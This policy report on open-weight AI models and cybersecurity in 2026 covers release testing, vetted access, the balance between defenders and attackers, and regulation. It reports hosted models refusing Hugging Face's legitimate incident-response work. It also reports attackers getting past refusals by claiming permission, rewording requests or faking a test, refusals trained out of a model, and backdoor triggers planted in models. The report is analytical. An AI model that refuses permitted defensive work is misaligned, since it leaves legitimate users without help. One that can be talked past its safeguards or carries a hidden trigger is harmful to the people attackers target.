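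Moonshot announced the release date for Kimi K3 before the British and US institutes had finished testing it. The institutes had a week for a preliminary assessment, and Moonshot then had four days to consider it. CAISI, the US institute, had taken 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. Sixteen days after Kimi K3's weights came out, the two institutes were still updating their work on it.

A hosted stage can also show how people try to misuse a model, which is why Thinking Machines recommends monitored public access before full release. Announcing the release date undermines this, because an attacker who knows that the weights will be available to download in eleven days has little reason to try anything on a service the developer monitors.

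Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before access widened, and that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.ai co-wrote this account, so it is not independent evidence that a bad result would have stopped the release. But the order is right, because publishing the weights depended on finishing the tests.

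Developers have commercial reasons to prefer a fixed release date, since customers can plan around it and rivals are close behind. If Moonshot had waited a month, GLM-5.3 would have overtaken Kimi K3 on hacking benchmarks before K3's weights were public. As a compromise, a developer could announce an earliest release date, the tests that must be complete by then, and the scores that would postpone release. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had followed this plan.

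### What developers reported about their tests

Any of these rules requires evidence, and developers have published very different amounts of it.

| Model | Tests before the weights were public | Modified version tested | Basis for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI's biology and cyber tests, with comparisons to closed and open models | Refusals removed, then further training in biology and hacking | Below OpenAI's High level, and little marginal risk |
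| Inkling | Internal tests and four outside organisations | Trained to comply with harmful requests | No material marginal risk |
| Kimi K3 | Joint preliminary assessment by two government institutes | None in the joint assessment | Date announced before the assessment |
| GLM-5.3 | Evaluation by vetted security partners | Not reported | Safety evaluations complete |

OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is still the most useful, because it includes the scores, the training methods and how the team might have underestimated the danger. Thinking Machines arguably involved more outsiders, but only one of its four outside testers, FAR.AI, tested hacking, along with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

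Thinking Machines reports that versions of Inkling with refusals trained away gave no new help with cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. However, its post on the release decision gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was. The post also describes no attempt to train these versions to be better at hacking, which OpenAI had tried with gpt-oss. It was published on 31 July, after the models had been released.

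The best cyber evidence on Kimi K3 before its release came from governments, which had more reason than Moonshot to look for problems but less access to the model. Limited disclosures were also common earlier. In July 2025, CFG noted that Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had published only a framework for moderating inputs and no capability tests.

Meta now promises a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed. The report will include the test results, the effort put into elicitation, the access outside testers had and the scores of comparable models. Meta will also update the report if it publishes the weights of a previously closed model. But it promises the report only "in a timely manner", so the report could come out after the weights. That may not matter much for a closed model, but for an open-weight model the report would be too late to affect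 the decision to release.

### Vetted access instead of publication

A developer that decides not to publish a model can still let some defenders use it. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with the surrounding cyber safeguards removed, and OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for hacking, for use in authorised research and security testing.

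Members must verify their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal statements. From September 2026, individual accounts also need a physical security key. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and rated it Critical, the level that requires the strongest safeguards under its framework. The rating did not prevent the release because OpenAI could attach conditions to it and can still withdraw access, neither of which a developer can do after publishing a model's weights.

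Defenders have already benefited. According to The Next Web, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could have combined, and Google fixed them. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's researchers found 81 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI did the searching itself, so these cases are better evidence of what the models can do for defence than of how well the vetting works.

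Hosted fine-tuning gives users more freedom than ordinary access does. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government contest for automated software repair had fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can let vetted defenders do similar work and still monitor them or revoke their access. The company concedes that fine-tuning also allows worse misuse, but the risk remains lower than with public weights because the provider can close an account if a criminal steals the login, and it can't disable weights that someone has downloaded.

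The main disadvantage is that the developer or a government decides who counts as a defender. When the US restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. OpenAI's named partners include large security firms such as Palo Alto Networks. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may find it harder to qualify. An organisation that can't send its code to an outside company gets no help from a hosted model.

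## Do open weights help defenders or attackers more?

Defenders who cannot send their code or data to an outside company can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Supporters of open weights therefore argue that publishing a model strengthens defence, even if the model is good at hacking. But attackers can download the same model and use it without waiting for anyone to install an update.

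### The industry letter

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised an open letter in response. The letter had 25 signatories at its launch on 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026), more than 70 in a later count by CBS News, and 235 on 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

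Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about competition and cost, but its signatories also argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to simulate and detect attacks. If many teams have such models, the signatories argue, they can find and repair more flaws. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that a fault at one of a few large providers would affect many customers. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace.

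The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which anyone can inspect and fix. The comparison is weak for flaws in the model itself, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer can read a faulty line of code and submit a correction. It is stronger for flaws in ordinary software, because many people can use a cheap model to look for them.

Semgrep, a software security firm, tested how well AI models find a common website flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. GLM-5.2 found such flaws for about $0.17 each, roughly an eighth of the cost with leading closed models, according to SC Media. It scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, compared with 37% for the best Claude model. This was a single run on one type of flaw, and GPT-5.5 reached 61% when Semgrep gave it better tools. Still, a volunteer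 project could afford to use GLM-5.2 regularly.

Many of the signatories, including NVIDIA and Amazon, sell the chips or computing time that people need to run open-weight models. Three days after the letter, Anthropic, which sells closed models, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposed a ban and agreed with much of the letter, but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting the public could take years. The imbalance is smaller in cybersecurity because software makers can often write a fix in days, although they can't make everyone install it.

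### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-documented case of an open-weight model helping a defender comes from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and needed to know what the intruder had reached. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first sent the material to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

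Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have a capable model ready before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals if it had already been enrolled for vetted access to a closed model, but it would still have had to send the credentials to another company. Being able to run a model privately is therefore a stronger argument for open weights than avoiding refusals. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, argues more broadly that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, The Next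 Web reports. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face for understanding a break-in that had already happened, not for preventing one.

### What attackers gain

An attacker with the weights can remove the model's refusals, and no provider can see what the attacker does next. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. They also gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

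Low cost helps both sides, but a defender has more to do after finding a flaw. Someone has to confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix, and every user has to install it. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of them, or about 6%, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Many of the reports were recent, so the figure was bound to rise. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and doesn't depend on a maintainer having time to work on it.

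Well-staffed defenders can do much better. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who said in April that a single release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in a first evaluation with AI. Holley concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing frontier cyber capabilities, also thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, through large-scale bug fixing and better network monitoring. But in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* he discusses how states could weaponise open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi through further training.

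### Why the order matters

The lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a head start, but only if they get the closed model first and act on what it finds. Suppose a defender uses a new closed model to find a serious flaw on day 0. The maintainers publish a fix on day 30, and half the affected systems have installed it by day 120. On day 150, someone publishes an open-weight model that is equally good at finding flaws.

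It took 90 days for half of the systems to install the fix. If the rest continue at the same rate, the share still exposed on day t, once the fix is out, is

0.5^((t − 30)/90).

On day 150 this is about 40%. The head start has protected most systems, but attackers with the open model still have plenty of targets. Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Systems still exposed when the open model arrives |
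|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The open model arrives on day 60 | 79% |
| The open model arrives on day 210 | 25% |
| The defender gets the closed model late and finds the flaw on day 100 | 86% |
| Half of the systems install the fix within 30 days of publication | 6% |

An extra two months of delay lowers the exposed share from 40% to 25%. Installing fixes three times as fast instead lowers it to 6%. If defenders get access late, they lose most of the time the lag would have given them.

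The example assumes that nobody else finds the flaw before day 150, which was never certain and is less likely now that people use AI. The security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Some people who find the same flaw may not report it.

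It also assumes that attackers need a model as good as the defender's. Once a fix is public, they don't, because the changed code shows them where to look. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* says that fixing an issue "sets a timer for its exploitation". Anand used a language model to turn a published fix for React, a tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, tested how quickly an open-weight model could turn public security fixes into an attack. It gave GLM-5.3 a released version of Firefox and the public changes to the browser's code since that release. The model picked out security fixes that users had not yet received, then built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026, taking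 12 to 48 hours for each, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research.

The six successes were not independent, because each attack also had to escape the part of Firefox that isolates web pages, and the model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw each time to do so. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to break Chrome the same way and failed. So an open-weight model cannot reliably break every browser this way, but attackers could have started on Firefox before any ordinary user received the fix.

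Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the code. Epoch recommends delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, and not fixing several flaws at once if attackers could combine them.

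### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, software makers disclosed so many serious flaws in a few days that some security specialists called the month "Black October". The largest case was in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an outsider take control of a server. The possibility of such an attack had been public since 2004, but researchers had not managed to make one work.

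Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that two groups found the attack with AI. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's models, and Wiz, a Google subsidiary, used Google's. Both groups relied on closed models and warned the PHP Foundation privately, so defenders came first, as the timing argument requires.

The release of the fix then went badly. The PHP Foundation gave users about 18 hours' notice to prepare, but someone accidentally released a video of the attack, which let others work out the details with AI, and a security company published its version of the fix six hours early. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Hackening* cites an Amazon report that exploitation had begun by 17 October, four days before the official fix, so attackers may not have needed the leak. It also cites an analysis of the 7.2 million most popular PHP sites, in which 46.1% of those that revealed their version were running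 one that PHP no longer supports. Maintainers produced limited fixes for some older versions, but many site owners will probably never install them.

The US National Security Agency urged owners to install the fix or take their sites offline, and some governments took sites down. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. The number of attempts doesn't measure break-ins, because automated tools can make thousands of attempts on sites that have already installed the fix.

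The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that the steep rise in vulnerability reports does not mean successful attacks have risen at the same rate. Some large technology companies and open-source projects used to report a couple of dozen critical flaws a month between them and now report about 600, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). Part of that increase is good news, because flaws are being fixed. Microsoft's largest-ever update fixed more than 1,400, many of which people had apparently found with Claude.

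There were real attacks in October too, and at least one of them involved a developer of open-weight models.

| Event | What happened | AI models named |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Disclosure and a fix, with attack attempts before and after | OpenAI's and Google's closed models, used by the people who found the flaws |
| GitLab and Java flaws | Disclosure and fixes | None |
| Intrusions at more than 100 companies | Break-ins by a criminal's AI agents | None |
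| Campaign against 400 financial institutions in Latin America | Largely automated attacks | Models from Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceX |
| Epoch AI's Firefox exploits | Research, with no known victims | GLM-5.3 |

Mother Jones, citing The Information, reports that the hackers in Latin America got past some safeguards by persuading the models that they were in a harmless test. This suggests that the hackers had not removed the refusals from at least some of the models. It isn't clear whether the hackers downloaded Moonshot's weights or used a hosted copy, or how much of the work each company's model did.

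Open-weight models probably played a larger part than these reports suggest. A provider can search its records for misuse of a closed model, as Anthropic does. But if attackers run a downloaded model, investigators usually have to find the attackers' machine to identify it. Evidence about defenders is also limited, because they seldom announce which model they used. One exception is the Internet Archive, which went offline during the PHP attacks. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that staff used Claude to write fixes for their older PHP versions and used models running on their own computers to simulate attacks.

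### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, had argued a few weeks before these events that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. By his account, GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He accepted that a leak would have caused more incidents, but he expected it to make an existing problem grow faster rather than create a new kind of disaster. He wrote that people who warned of unprecedented harm had made a testable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

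Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He says he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. He concedes that he should have defined "fine", and that some AI safety researchers had reasonably described a new period of instability. He thinks the important distinction is between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He also points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. A criminal using Epoch's Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to lure people to the right web page.

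The events of October do not show whether he was right. The best-documented discoveries came from closed models, so they are poor evidence about the effect of releasing GLM-5.3. One quiet month is also a weak test, because criminals need time to adapt a new model and victims may not notice a break-in until much later.

A larger problem with his comparison is that some defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August. Firefox's developers alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. If the weights of Mythos Preview had been public in April, attackers could have used the model to search for those flaws before they were fixed. The delay may therefore partly explain the calm after GLM-5.3's release, in which case the calm is poor evidence that the delay was unnecessary.

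### Are limits on closed models pointless?

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks governments should stop trying to keep powerful models away from criminals, an effort he calls an "unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He thinks policymakers should prepare for a world where anyone can run a model as good as Mythos on a desktop computer, and focus on securing government and private systems.

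Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was not especially skilled. He gave vague instructions, let Claude work out the details, and edited his CV on the server he was attacking from, which is how researchers learned his name. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren argues that a free model such as Qwen 3.6 could now do the same job.

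The example supports him on ordinary hacking. Safeguards are also a clumsy tool, since they let this hacker through but blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

The example is less helpful for the hardest attacks. In June, when Uren wrote, the best open-weight models could find many flaws but were bad at building exploits. Drew Dennison of Semgrep told SC Media soon afterwards that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at this. GLM-5.3 reached that level in August, but by then the restrictions on Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start of about four months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that closed models will keep their lead, which would give defenders a similar head start with each new generation.

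The value of such a delay depends on whether attackers can use published fixes. In the earlier example, if the open model is public from day 0, the average system is exposed to it for about 160 days: 30 before the fix exists and about 130 more before the owner installs it. If the open model arrives on day 150, the average exposure falls by two-thirds, to about 52 days. But if attackers can use an older open model to exploit the flaw as soon as the fix appears on day 30, the delay protects only the first 30 days.

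Months of delay therefore matter most for flaws that are still secret. For flaws with a public fix, Uren's advice to work on security itself is better, because only installing the fix faster reduces exposure. Governments can do both, but restrictions that keep defenders from using closed models would waste some of the time they are meant to gain.

### Controls that pass to whoever runs the weights

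Defenders who choose an open-weight model take on work that a provider would otherwise do. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance published in October 2026, consider openness alone a poor measure of risk because the model's use and safeguards matter too. An organisation that downloads the weights has to set up its own input filters, output checks, access limits and human supervision. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend several layers of controls that staff can update quickly, since a retrained model may arrive too late for a new threat.

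They first advise checking where a model file came from. Someone may have altered the model before passing it on, and tests of its behaviour can easily miss a hidden instruction. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid one in a small Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, it output the project's passwords. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

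A cryptographic signature lets the user confirm that a model file is the one the developer published. Microsoft and NVIDIA want organisations to record a missing signature as an unresolved risk. However, a valid signature doesn't show what the developer put into the model.

Securing an open-weight model is extra work that falls mostly on legitimate users. A criminal who downloads an uncensored model from a stranger could also get one with a backdoor, but has no customers to protect and no need for filters. A large bank can assign a team to the work, but a small hospital may have one person looking after all its computers. The hospital could pay a company to host the model with safeguards in place, but it would then have to send its data off-site, which it may have chosen open weights to avoid.

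## What can governments require when weights cannot be recalled?

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's closed models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By 1 July, Fable 5 was available again worldwide, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over who else could use Mythos 5. No government could have cut off access to Kimi K3 this way after Moonshot published it. Officials can give orders to companies that host, sell or buy a published model, but they can't switch off the copies.

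### Before, during and after publication

The earlier a measure takes effect, the more it can prevent. Most measures also work only on people and companies within the government's jurisdiction.

| When | Measure | Whom it can bind | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Mandatory tests, with power to block a release | Developers in the country or dependent on its market | Other developers abroad |
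| Before | Export controls on chips | Chipmakers and cloud companies | Developers who already have enough chips |
| At publication | Duty to report test results | The same developers as mandatory tests | Attackers, who can still download the model |
| At publication | Duty on hosting sites to check or remove files | Sites such as Hugging Face | Sites abroad and copies already downloaded |
| After | Limits on commercial hosting | Cloud companies | People with their own processors |
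| After | Rules on public purchasing or disclosure of use | Agencies and law-abiding companies | Criminals |
| After | Liability | Developers and hosts that a court can reach | Anonymous users and most firms abroad |
| After | Warnings to defenders | Nobody | Owners who ignore them |

A takedown order has to come very quickly. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours, so many people may already have the file if a site removes it the next day. A site could check files before making them public, but it would need some way to tell which of the many modified models are dangerous.

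### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already sets binding rules for general-purpose models, including those with open weights. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use, have to meet only the last two requirements.

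Many downloadable models don't qualify for this exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or require certain users to obtain a separate licence. Kimi K3 requires a separate licence for larger companies that sell access to models, so it probably doesn't count as open-source under the Act.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", a category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers. A developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below the line. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

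C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so a model of that kind would reach 10²⁵ operations at about 16 trillion tokens. Training on tens of trillions of tokens is common for large models, so the strongest open-weight models are probably over the line.

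The legislators reasoned that an open licence tells people how a model works but doesn't make it less dangerous. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Act's preamble calls early notice especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, the risks to examine include cyberattacks, and testers should try to elicit as much capability from a model as realistic attackers could. For an open-weight model, this should mean fine-tuning it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

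Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. Although the Commission could make a developer stop distributing weights in Europe, it could not make people who had already downloaded them delete their copies. The Act also doesn't require approval before a release, so the Commission would have to find the problem and act before the developer uploads the weights.

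The rules apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and the guidelines count making a model downloadable from a public repository as offering it. If a developer in Beijing excludes Europe in its licence, European companies that build the model into their products take on the duties, but an attacker in Europe can still download the file. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most malicious fine-tuning uses far less than that, and a criminal who exceeded the threshold wouldn't report it.

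### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deployment as making a model available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing weights. A developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish, and follow, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer for breaking these rules, but it can't block a release because of a bad test result.

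The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the same estimate, a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the law may not cover some of the strongest open-weight models, wherever their developers are based.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision would have mattered most for open weights, but legislators dropped it in later amendments. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). As in California, whether the Illinois law applies to downloadable models depends on whether publishing weights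 counts as deployment.

### The ban that Washington considered

After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, senior US officials debated sanctions and a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open-weight models. They also considered barring American cloud companies from doing business with those developers, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

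Officials had been working on milder options since 2025, including security warnings and an executive order to make US hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies "back off". According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, he warned against frightening the large cloud companies, because start-ups would then move to "sketchier providers". He is right from a security point of view, since a large cloud company can at least monitor how its customers use the model.

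Companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta strongly opposed the plans, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August, White House officials told US developers that a new voluntary testing programme would exclude Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CAISI can still download and test these models, but only after their release.

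*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on its trade blacklist over distillation. It describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American models. In November, officials discussed making US companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Disclosure might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not stop hackers from using the models.

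A bill that advanced in Congress in September would similarly promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

### Anthropic's alternative

In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that keeping US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that whether open weights pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

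The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A company can oppose a ban and still want rules that its competitors would find hard to meet. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that such rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors.

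The test's effect on open-weight models depends on what counts as passing. If a developer can pass by adding safeguards, as with OpenAI's High level, the test could keep strong open-weight models off the market while similarly capable closed ones stay on sale. This would favour Anthropic, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk. If open-weight models were exempt, the releases that are hardest to correct would go untested.

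Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial thresholds exempt start-ups and universities, but they could also exempt a small company that fine-tunes someone else's weights into a dangerous model.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in the autumn, would let only the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, and only a federal court in Washington grant the request. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role as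 a guard against abuse but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him, replied that a government facing a dangerous model should block it first and argue afterwards.

For open weights, Mowshowitz's sequence is better. A court that wrongly delays publication for two weeks sets the developer back two weeks, but if the developer is free to publish while the court takes two weeks to reach the right decision, thousands of people may have downloaded the weights before the ruling.

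### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published an essay with five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

- Developers must assess risks when they start to train a leading model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders must test and audit models, with power to stop training, internal use or release.
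- Independent evaluators must have access to the company similar to that of its employees.
- Developers must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor.
- Authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards fall short of its capabilities.

The waiting period is meant to slow AI systems that build better AI systems and would not delay the publication of weights. The second and fifth principles would affect publication most. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they followed the safety rules.

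Mowshowitz supports many of these ideas, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he doubts a law could specify a risk report that an uncooperative company couldn't game. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

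### Bills in Congress

By early December, three bills would have given the federal government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; liability when models take unintended actions that harm others |
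| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of them would override stronger state laws. This was a marked change from the first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would have had the federal government take over regulation from California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would also override state laws and would give the federal government power to block models.

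The MONITOR Act's licence suits open weights best, because the government would have to decide before anyone could download the model. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would create a power to shut down models already in use. Such a power would work much better on a hosted service than on open weights.

To assign liability under the SAFE AI Act, a court would have to decide how much of the harm was the developer's fault if someone downloaded a model, removed its refusals and ran it as an agent that attacked a third party. Amodei would divide responsibility according to fault, which is fair but gives a developer little idea before release of how much it might owe. An American developer would have to take the possibility of liability seriously, but a foreign developer with no American assets could ignore it.

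Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, any ability a closed model has when the bill passes would be available in a downloadable model 11 to 14 months before those measures begin.

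The dispute over open models predates these drafts. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes critics who thought the original FRONTIER Act would let a hostile regulator change the thresholds and crush open-source AI. He answers that no law can both let anyone upload any model and deal with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. A law could restrict only the strongest models, but the critics' worry about who sets the thresholds would remain.

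None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections and take control in January, but their leaders had not decided how to handle AI policy, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### A safe harbour for scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, favours competing with Chinese open-weight models over restricting them. Leading American developers want Congress to give them a safe harbour, or legal protection, from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies claiming the safe harbour be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

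The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute also cites a 2025 CAISI test that used common jailbreaks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

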